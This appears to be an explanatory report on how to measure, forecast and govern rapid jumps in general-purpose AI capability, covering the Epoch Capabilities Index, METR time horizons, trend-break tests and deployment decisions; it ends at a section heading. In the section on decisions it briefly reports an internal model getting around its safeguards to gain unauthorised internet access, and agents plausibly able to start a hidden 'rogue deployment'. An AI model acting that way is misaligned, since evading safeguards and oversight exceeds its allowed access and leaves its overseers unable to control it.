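# How to weigh rapid gains in general-purpose AI capability

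## What a rapid capability gain is and what has to be decided

A rapid capability gain is a large increase, over a short time, in what artificial intelligence (AI) models can do. The companies that build the models and the governments that oversee them then have to decide how fast to build on the new model, who may use it and whether to hold it back, usually before anyone has had time to study its effects. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this the "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, but those who wait for firm evidence may leave society exposed.

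The *International AI Safety Report* is a survey of AI safety science. Governments initiated it at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, and its advisers come from more than 30 countries and international organisations. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests advanced models and informs the public about their abilities and risks. Epoch AI, a research institute, tracks trends in AI and publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single capability score that it estimates from many tests.

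### Models, tests and effects

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, such as writing, coding and research. It is a large network of numerical connections whose strengths, called "weights", change during training. In pre-training, developers run vast amounts of text, images or sound through the network, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model, for example by rewarding correct answers to mathematical problems. Most people use models only through a system such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software.

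The division into stages matters to anyone who wants to control the pace. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) pointed out in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the large gains of 2025 came mostly without bigger training runs. A developer can therefore raise capability considerably between pre-training runs, and a rule based only on the size of those runs will miss part of the gain.

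A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Because the frontier moves, the term is hard to write into law. The EU AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Regulators use computing power as a stand-in. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, they presume a model has such capabilities when its training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The independent experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the law, assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would carry these duties. They also warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. The Commission can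 change the threshold, but it has to keep doing so as the frontier moves.

Researchers compare models by scoring them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, the leading score rose from about 75% in December 2024 to 85% in 2025. A benchmark is no longer useful for comparing the best models once they answer nearly every question correctly. The ECI is meant to be a steadier measure, and combines at least four benchmark scores per model from a pool of more than three dozen benchmarks. Even a good score is an imperfect guide to how well a model does useful work. In 2025, leading models matched experts on many examinations but succeeded less than 40% of the time on realistic workplace tests such as simulated customer service. Bengio and colleagues call this difference between test results and real-world performance the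 "evaluation gap".

Capability is also only one of the things that determine a model's effect on the world. The EU code distinguishes it from a model's propensities, which are its tendencies to behave in certain ways, and its affordances, which include the tools, computing power and human oversight around it. For example, the ability to find security flaws in software is a capability, the tendency to look for them unasked is a propensity, and the internet access needed to exploit them is an affordance. The effect also depends on whether defenders or criminals get to use the model first.

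Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, bases much of his case for regulation on this point. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the risk from AI is not fixed, because it depends on how developers train, test and safeguard their models and on what governments require of them. Amodei sells these models, so he has an interest in the view that careful companies can make them safe. But the distinction between capability and risk does not depend on his argument, because a higher benchmark score shows that something new has become possible without showing how often it will happen or to whom.

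### What people mean by a jump

The word "jump" can refer to three different events. A single model can score far above the trend, after which progress continues at the old rate. The rate of progress can rise and stay higher, which is a trend break. Or one particular skill can appear abruptly while the overall score hardly moves.

OpenAI's GPT-4 may be an example of the single outlying model. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), it came out in March 2023 and topped the ECI for roughly a year, while the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. But a long lead is weak evidence of a large gain, because a model can also stay ahead when its rivals improve slowly.

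The evidence for a trend break is better. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated chance (usually 50%). Its growth sped up by 40% in October 2024.

In a simple straight-line trend, capability at time *t* is *a* + *bt*, where *a* is the starting level and *b* is the yearly gain. An outlying model amounts to a temporary or permanent increase in *a*, and a trend break is an increase in *b*. If scores rise by 10 points a year, a one-off gain of 10 points that later models keep means that every future level is reached one year earlier. If the rate instead doubles to 20 points a year, capability is one year ahead of the old trend after one year and three years ahead after three. When the new model appears, nobody can tell the two cases apart from its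 score alone. Doing so requires scores from later models, and the first decisions will have been made by then.

A one-off jump and a steeper trend can also happen together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted one line to ordinary models and another to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. On three of the four measures, the reasoning models showed both a jump and a trend two to three times as steep. The fourth, an index of unusual machine-learning tasks under tight limits, showed no acceleration, although it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. The other three concentrate on mathematics and programming, where developers can train models intensively because a computer can check the answers. The finding is solid for those fields but can't be assumed to hold in others.

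A skill can appear abruptly even when the underlying improvement is smooth. For example, a model might have to get all ten steps of a task right. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes the task about 11% of the time (0.8^10). If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes the task about 60% of the time.

Software security offers a real example. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities by itself. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious flaws, more than 3.5 times the monthly record from before the model's release. The count does not separate out the flaws that AI found, but the timing is consistent with AI having contributed. Disclosures jumped suddenly, but the models' skill had been growing since at least the previous year. Bengio and colleagues reported that during 2025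 the rate at which leading models wrote a working attack on a real flaw at the first attempt rose from below 10% to almost 30%.

### The decisions and who takes them

A developer that has a much better model faces several choices, which it can make separately. It can train a stronger model or wait. It can use the new model internally, offer it to a few trusted users or release it to the public, and it can move staff and money into safeguards. Legislators have to decide whether to regulate any of these choices.

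| Decision | Who takes it | A case from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Train a stronger model, or wait | The developer | Anthropic moved pre-training of its next generation from November to January at the earliest |
| Use the model inside the company | The developer | Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model in research on later models |
| Release it to a few users | The developer | Partners of Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws before its public release |
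| Release it to everyone | The developer; in the EU, the Commission can recall a model | Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve |
| Strengthen safeguards | The developer | Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work |
| Legislate | National parliaments, the EU and US states | Illinois passed a transparency law |

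Most of these cases come from a single announcement on 30 November 2026, which Constantin (2026) describes in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Anthropic's delay was a precaution, and Amodei stressed that no security incident had caused it. OpenAI had a more pressing reason to delay training its most powerful models in September: an internal model had got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. In both cases, waiting risks losing ground to competitors. Amodei called six weeks "substantial", since only a few months usually separate the leading US companies, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

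The OpenAI incident also shows why internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, deserves its own decision. Public release exposes a model to misuse by strangers, whereas internal deployment puts it to work on the company's own systems, possibly including the research that produces its successor. Outsiders see very little of this internal use, though METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a risk report in 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing.

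European rules focus on models that reach the market. The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. Companies that sign the voluntary code promise lighter tests throughout development, but they only have to do the full risk assessment before the model goes on the market. These companies also decide for themselves what level of risk is acceptable. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, considers this arrangement valuable because a company that has fixed its limits in advance cannot loosen them just before a release.

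Developers have even more freedom in the United States. In May 2026, the White House dropped a draft order for 90 days of federal safety testing after industry objected. Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* that six competing developers signed a voluntary safety pact in September, without mandatory outside audits or penalties. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers to disclose safety information. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposes going further by giving the government power to block a release based on outside tests.

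### Why speed matters as well as level

Two countries could reach the same level of AI capability, one in a year and the other in five, and face quite different problems on the way. Evaluators need time to design and run tests, developers to build safeguards and find out where they fail, and firms and schools to work out what the new model is good for. Researchers can measure the model's effects on jobs or crime only after people have used it for a while, so good evidence about it may arrive when its successor is already in use.

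Making and enforcing law takes longer. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them, including through recalls, began a year later. The Code of Practice alone took nine months to draft. In the US, Amodei allows several years for Congress to act.

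To illustrate the effect of speed, suppose developer A releases a new model every six months and developer B releases one every two months. Each model needs its own safeguards, which are ready four months after its release.

| Months | A's newest model | A's safeguards fit | B's newest model | B's safeguards fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 1 | none | 1 | none |
| 2–4 | 1 | none | 2 | none |
| 4–6 | 1 | model 1 | 3 | model 1 |
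| 6–8 | 2 | model 1 | 4 | model 2 |
| 8–10 | 2 | model 1 | 5 | model 3 |
| 10–12 | 2 | model 2 | 6 | model 4 |

A's newest model lacks finished safeguards for eight months of the year, while B's lacks them all year. From the fourth month on, B's most recently finished safeguards are for a model two generations old. If B's safety team can handle only one model at a time, B falls further behind, because the team finishes three sets of safeguards in a year while B releases six models.

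How much this matters depends on how much capability each model adds. Once the first safeguards are in place, the average gap between the capability in use and the capability that safeguards cover equals the monthly gain multiplied by the months that safeguards take. If every model adds the same amount, *g*, A gains *g*/6 a month and has an average gap of 4 × *g*/6, or two-thirds of *g*. B gains *g*/2 a month, and its average gap is 2*g*, three times as large. But if each of B's models adds only *g*/3, its average gap equals A's. A faster rise in capability or slower work on safeguards widens the gap, but more frequent releases alone do not.

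The same arithmetic applies to legislation. During a law that takes three years to pass, A brings out six new models and B eighteen.

In practice, old safeguards usually give some protection against a new model, and defenders can use the new model too. A developer can also finish the safeguards before release, as Anthropic now intends to do with its filters against misuse. The public then faces no gap, but if staff use the model in the meantime, part of the exposure occurs inside the company instead.

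Anyone deciding how to act on a new model therefore needs to know whether capability has really jumped, how soon the next gain may come, and whether AI's own contribution to AI research is driving the gains. They then need to find out what dangerous abilities the model has, and how its dangerous and useful abilities lead to harm or benefit. Only after that do they choose what to do, on incomplete evidence, and which thresholds, outside checks or delays will put the choice into effect.

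## Measuring whether capability has jumped

A single benchmark can track only a short part of the trend, because older models fail nearly all of a hard one and newer models pass nearly all of an easy one. Researchers therefore rely mostly on Epoch AI's ECI and METR's time horizon to judge whether a new model's capability has jumped. Both use the same S-shaped curve, which relates a model's chance of success to the gap between its ability and the task's difficulty. The main difference is that Epoch AI estimates difficulty from the models' scores, while METR measures how long the task takes people.

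### From many benchmarks to one score

The ECI comes out of item response theory, the branch of statistics that lets examiners compare students who sat different papers. Its basic equation is:

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty, on the same scale. The discrimination, a, sets how steeply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

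Suppose model A is tested only on an easy benchmark with a difficulty of 1 and gets 73% right. Model B is tested only on a hard benchmark with a difficulty of 4 and gets 27% right. Let a be 1 for both. Since σ(1) is 0.73, A's ability is one unit above its benchmark's difficulty, so A's ability is 2. Since σ(−1) is 0.27, B's ability is one unit below its benchmark's difficulty, so B's ability is 3. B is the stronger model, although its raw score is much lower and the two were never tested on the same benchmark.

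In practice nobody knows the difficulties beforehand, so a computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the recorded scores. Models that took both easy and hard benchmarks make it possible to place those benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI uses this method for the ECI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) set it out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, where they applied the equation to whole benchmarks instead of single questions, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

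The equation contains only differences between ability and difficulty, so the scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. On the published ECI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between two models released less than 14 months apart. Epoch AI also publishes curves that convert an ECI value into the expected score on each benchmark.

A single number can't capture everything about a model. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall ability predicted and worse on one that involves images, while some of Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. They also think the method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models have done well so far. These benchmarks separate the best models from one another.

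The top scores are also less precise than a ranking suggests. In data Epoch AI collected on 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 held the record at 162.5, with a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8. The previous record holder, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 161.7, well inside that interval. The record has lately risen by about 14 points a year, so an error of three points in either direction equals two to three months of progress.

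### How METR fits a time horizon

From January 2026 until it added much longer tasks in November, METR used a set of 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, and METR uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. For 29% of the tasks METR had no usable timings and relied on expert estimates, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR then sets up the model with suitable tools, which is part of elicitation, and runs it six times on each task. Finally it fits this curve:

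P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the item response equation with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%.

A model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length, even at its time horizon, where it is about even on average. METR's example is GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon also isn't the time a model can work alone, because it is based on how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish much faster.

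The curve can slope gently, as it does for Claude Opus 4.6. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes its figures from METR's data file, gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Twelve hours is about ten times as long as 70 minutes, or 3.4 doublings, so β has to be about 0.41 per doubling for success to fall from 80% to 50%. The curve then gives a 40% chance of success on a 24-hour task and 30% on a 48-hour task. Near the horizon, each doubling of task length lowers the success rate by only about ten percentage points. So if a few lucky or unlucky results shift the measured success rate on long tasks by ten points, the estimated horizon roughly doubles or halves.

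That is more likely when the task set has too few tasks that are hard for the model. To locate the horizon, METR needs tasks that the model mostly solves and tasks that it mostly fails, but the longest tasks in this set take people only about 30 hours, and there are few long ones. Running the model on the same task again adds little information. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the time a model either succeeded on every attempt at a task or failed on every attempt, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent. METR calculates its error range by repeatedly resampling the tasks at random and refitting the curve. When a sample leaves out most of the tasks that the model fails, there is little data to limit how high the estimate goes.

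| Model | Announced or released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.4 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 3.3 to 13.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 5.3 to 60.6 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

METR published its Mythos Preview result with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. The result shows that the model could do long tasks, but not whether it was a little better than Opus 4.6 or several times better.

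Adding tasks does help make estimates more precise. In January 2026, METR (2026) put Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The table shows nearly the same horizon with a much narrower interval, after METR had enlarged the task set and corrected an error in its fitting. But changing the tasks can also change the trend. Switching from the old set to the new one cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, from 165 to 131 days (METR, 2026), which is a large change to come from the choice of tasks alone. The doubling time over the whole period stayed at about 196 days.

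### What a point or a doubling is worth

One degree on a thermometer is the same difference in temperature anywhere on the scale. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. If so, a trend on a capability chart may look straight or exponential partly because of the scale, and two jumps that look equal may not be.

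METR assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI model rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time the task takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian instead let the relationship take any rising shape and fitted it to METR's data on 26 models. They found that difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose roughly as METR assumes outside that range. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

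Nguyen and Fithian also found partial support for METR's chart. Their method gives each model an ability score as well as a time horizon, and after rescaling, the ability scores almost matched METR's published horizons. METR's numbers may therefore be a good guide to models' relative ability even where the horizon lengths in minutes are wrong. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

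The kind of work affects the measured time horizon more than these corrections do. METR has found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software tasks. A jump in the headline figure therefore shows improvement only in well-specified software work, and other fields need their own measurements.

### Testing for a faster trend

In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. It fitted eight curves to each. In the formulas, y is the score, t is time in years, and the other letters are constants estimated from the data.

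| Curve | Formula | What happens to progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | It stays at one rate |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, one for the rest | It can step up, change rate or both |
| Line with a possible bend | y = a + bt, with at most one change of slope | It may change rate once |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | It speeds up slightly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | It speeds up steadily |
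| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | It speeds up, depending on p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | It speeds up ever more |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | It becomes infinite at a fixed date |

A flexible curve will nearly always fit past data better than a straight line, even if it is useless for prediction. Epoch AI therefore used expanding-window validation. It fitted each curve to the early models only, predicted the later ones and recorded the error. It then added one more observation to the fitted data and repeated the process until it ran out of data. For the ECI, the first window ended in June 2024. The main test was the average error over the following six months.

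Epoch AI also checked whether the winning curve depended on a few data points, by leaving out single models or blocks of data. It repeated the analysis with four ways of selecting the models, because a company that releases models more often can appear to progress faster. The main conclusions held each time.

The finding of a one-off step and a steeper trend comes from the ECI, time horizons and mathematics, where the reasoning split predicted best. On WeirdML, the single line predicted best. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not concentrated their recent training on such conditions. The acceleration may therefore be narrower than the other three measures suggest, unless the WeirdML record is too short to show a real change.

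The evidence that progress sped up is much stronger than the evidence about the shape of the new trend. Several other accelerating curves fit the data almost as well as the split trend. Those curves imply that progress is still speeding up, while the split implies that it moved to a new, steady rate. Their forecasts differ little over six months but very greatly over several years. The study also can't isolate the cause, because around the time reasoning models appeared, developers also began to use more computing power for each answer and more reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful results).

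Epoch AI later separated reasoning models from the others again, using the ECI data from September 2026. The top score had risen by 14 points a year among reasoning models and 6 among the others. When the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, their trend line started almost 5 points above that of the other models, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

### Mythos Preview and the danger of judging by one model

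Claude Mythos Preview appeared to start another break in the trend. Anthropic tracks its models on its own version of the ECI, which includes internal benchmarks, so its scores aren't comparable with Epoch AI's. Anthropic's scores had followed a nearly straight line until April 2026, but Mythos Preview scored well above that line.

Anthropic calculated the speed-up twice, placing the break in the trend at a different model each time. With the break at Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, progress went from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a speed-up of 1.86 times. With the break at Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it went from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, or 4.28 times. The two estimates of the new rate differ by nearly 40 points a year, more than twice the old rate. The later break gives the larger speed-up because the new trend line then depends mainly on two models released two months apart.

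On Anthropic's chart, Opus 4.6 scores about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161. At the earlier rate of 15.7 points a year, that 8-point gain should have taken about six months (8 ÷ 15.7 = 0.51 years). It took two, so progress was three times as fast as before. The fitted figure of 4.28 is higher partly because a fitted line need not pass through both scores, and partly because these scores are only readings from a chart. Errors of two points are normal for an index of this kind. If Mythos Preview had scored two points lower, the speed-up would have been 2.3 times, and if it had scored two points higher, 3.8 times.

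Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which was back on the old trend. Mythos Preview's higher score was still valid, and anyone assessing what that model could do had to take it seriously. But Opus 4.7 was a good reason not to expect every later model to continue from the new level at the new rate. Mythos Preview may have scored higher because it was larger than the Opus models, which would be a gain that Anthropic could not repeat every two months.

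Results from later models support the lower of Anthropic's two estimates. METR has since found that scores on Anthropic's index rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). It looks as though progress at Anthropic sped up some months before Mythos Preview, and the model scored above even the faster trend.

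Public scores show less of a change. In Epoch AI's data, which don't include Mythos Preview, the Opus models gained 7.0 points in the six months from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, or about 13.6 points a year. They gained 11.6 points in the eight months from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5, or about 17.5 a year. The second rate is 1.3 times the first, and errors in the individual scores could account for much of the difference. Anthropic's index may show a larger change because its internal benchmarks are closer to the work the company trains its models for, or because Epoch AI's benchmarks miss part of a real gain.

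A government would have planned for the wrong trend if it had read the April result as a fourfold speed-up, and would have missed a near doubling on Anthropic's own measure if it had dismissed the result after Opus 4.7.

### Is progress levelling off?

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same kind of data. It argues that an S-curve fits METR's horizons at least as well as an exponential does. The simplest version models the horizon as h = γσ(δ₁d + δ₂), where d is a model's release date, γ is the ceiling and the two δs set the timing and steepness. This curve starts out almost exponential, is steepest at its inflection point and then levels off. When fitted to 15 record-setting models up to November 2025, the curve had its inflection point on 6 June 2025, so the slowdown would already have begun.

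The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. But this comparison favours the S-curve, because Ge and colleagues chose its parameters to minimise that error, while METR minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Without logarithms, the result depends almost entirely on the newest models, because a 10% miss on a horizon of 160 minutes weighs 1,600 times as much as a 10% miss on one of 4 minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested the curve only on the data they had used to fit it. METR also objects that, before growth visibly slows, tiny differences in the data can greatly change an S-curve's estimated ceiling.

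Scores published since then don't fit the simple S-curve, whose ceiling is always twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the supposed inflection and had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, so a curve that passes through that score must level off below about 4.6 hours. Opus 4.6, released on the date printed on the preprint, reached about 12 hours, and even the lower end of its interval, 5.3 hours, is above that ceiling. For Mythos Preview, the lower end is 8.5 hours.

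Ge and colleagues also proposed a more interesting version, in which capability is the product of two technologies:

h = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ × r(d))

Here b is the quality of the base model and r is the quality of its reasoning, and each follows its own S-curve. While one levels off, the other can keep the total growing at a nearly exponential rate. Growth stops only when the last technology has matured and nothing new has replaced it. The estimated inflection points are November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. Until about July 2026, this version gives much the same forecast as METR's exponential, so scores from before then can't distinguish the two.

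METR published its newest results just after that date, in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the time horizons using a set that includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures show no sign of the predicted plateau.

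The results count against the two-part S-curve but can't yet rule it out, because only five months had passed since the supposed inflection point. Results on the longest tasks are also uncertain. METR had to estimate how long people would need for them, and Nguyen and Fithian point out that difficulty may not rise with length in the same way for very long tasks as for shorter ones.

The main argument of Ge and colleagues doesn't depend on their dates. If exponential growth is a chain of separate breakthroughs, it will last only as long as new ones keep arriving, and a good fit to past data can't guarantee that. They said continued exponential growth was also plausible, and did not offer their curves as a firm forecast.

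### The latest scores

The ECI trend has been steady since late 2024, with no second break. Claude Fable 5 set the record of 162.5 in June 2026, half a point above the trend line. No model in the September data had beaten it, and the strongest July releases, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 161.6 and 161.1. This twelve-week gap between records was not evidence of a slowdown, because an earlier one, from December 2024 to March 2025, had lasted almost fifteen weeks.

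Epoch AI also used the trend to project a score of 168.0 for a record-setting model on 12 November 2026, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174.1. A model released that day would have needed more than 174 points to stand out clearly from the trend, which would have put it about five months ahead of schedule. Mythos Preview was only about 5 points above the old trend on Anthropic's index. On a comparable scale, a jump of that size would have fallen inside the interval. One model's ECI score can therefore confirm a very large jump, but confirming a moderate one takes scores from several models.

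For its update, METR also tested models on work that a computer can't easily mark, and they did much worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such tests are too new for researchers to calculate a long-term trend. A sudden gain in judgement would matter for AI research and many other kinds of work, but for now it would be harder to measure than a gain in programming.

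## Forecasting the next jump

Forecasters can extend past trends in test scores and computing power, use scaling laws to estimate what a bigger training run will achieve, ask people for their judgement, or build a mathematical model of AI development. Since 2024, trends have been a fair guide to benchmark scores about a year ahead. Forecasts of when a particular skill would appear, and what effects it would have, have been much less accurate.

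### Extending the trend

The simplest forecast needs only a series of scores and a rate of growth. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.55 units a year on their original capability scale, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. They extended this trend three years, to October 2028, and converted the result into a time horizon of 17 weeks. The interval for that horizon is 2.6 to 30 weeks, because small differences on the capability scale become large ones in task length.

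They also tested the method on past data. A line fitted to data up to the start of September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. They chose that cutoff to make the test hard, because reasoning models were about to appear. The error was small only because the forecast was short. Ho and colleagues estimate that progress ran at 0.352 units a year before the 2024 trend break and 0.689 after it. A forecaster who misses such a break is wrong by about 0.34 units after one year and by 1.0 after three, which is nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

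In simulations, Ho and colleagues detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months, but their method also raised a false alarm in 38% of the cases without any acceleration. If there is a 20% chance that progress has sped up, and the method never misses a real speed-up, the chance that an alarm is correct is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.38), or about 40%. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, as Ho and colleagues recommend.

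Forecasters also have to choose which past period to extrapolate from. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) used the average of the previous six years, when the time horizon at 80% success doubled about every seven months. It projected that models would complete hours-long software projects by 2027 or 2028. METR measured an 80% horizon of just over three hours in May 2026, three months after the report came out.

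Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR, accounted for a faster recent trend but still forecast too low. On 14 January 2026, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. The record was then about five hours. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), on the same blog, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December. In November, using a longer set of tasks, METR estimated a horizon of about 40 hours for the best models. That is at the top of Cotra's January range and well below the February guess, though the change of tasks makes the comparison rough.

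Cotra's forecast for the ECI, made on the same day, has held up better. The top score was 154 and rising by 15.5 points a year, so Cotra predicted 169 for the end of 2026. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since reached 166. An error in the growth rate affects a forecast less when scores rise linearly than when they double several times a year.

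Long tasks create a further problem for time horizons. A team can split a project of several months into parts, which is hard to do with a one-hour debugging job. Cotra suggests that once models can reliably do tasks of about 80 hours, groups of them might handle much larger projects by dividing the work. The measured horizon could then rise sharply without a matching gain in any one model's skill. Cotra doubts that this will work fully, since dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months. Nguyen and Fithian's finding that equal multiples of task length are not equally hard is another reason to be careful with long extrapolations.

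Slow early gains in percentage scores can hide steady progress. On the S-shaped curve behind the ECI, the same gain in ability can raise a score from 2% to 5% on a very hard benchmark and from 27% to 50% on a moderately hard one. Todd (2026) admits underrating this effect in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In August 2025, Todd predicted that models would score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

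### From computing power to capability

A forecaster can extrapolate what goes into the models instead of their scores. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply three yearly growth rates in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*. Each year, a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing power, companies spend 2.5 times as much on computing power, and better algorithms need only a third as much of it for the same result. The product is 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which they round down to tenfold growth a year in "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms.

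Each factor is uncertain, and the errors compound. Bengio and colleagues report that algorithmic efficiency may be growing by a factor of two to six each year. Over four years, that range becomes a gain of between 16-fold and almost 1,300-fold.

Turning computing power into capability takes a second step. Ho and colleagues use this equation:

C = k ln F + b

In the equation C = k ln F + b, C is capability, F is the number of arithmetic operations in training, and b rises as algorithms improve. The estimate of k is 0.168, so if training compute grows fourfold a year, it adds 0.168 × ln 4, or 0.23 units. Better algorithms add an estimated 0.30 units a year. The total of 0.53 is close to the observed 0.55, which is expected because the algorithmic part was estimated from the same data. The equation is more useful for estimating what would happen if an input changed. If developers stopped increasing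 training compute, progress would fall to about 0.30 units a year, a little over half the present rate, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 0.5. This forecast assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same pace without larger training runs.

Developers use scaling laws for a narrower purpose, which is to predict how a planned training run will turn out. A typical law has the form:

L = L₀ + A × C^(−α)

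Here L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, and C is the computing power. L₀ is a floor that more computing power cannot lower, while A and α come from fitting the curve to smaller training runs. If α is 0.05, ten times the computing power cuts the part of the loss above the floor by about 11%.

According to Bengio and colleagues, scaling laws have held across six orders of magnitude of model size, but they are observed regularities that may fail at larger scales. Scaling laws also predict technical measures, which may have little to do with what users will pay for. For example, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 even though it had improved as the scaling laws predicted.

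### Can skills appear without warning?

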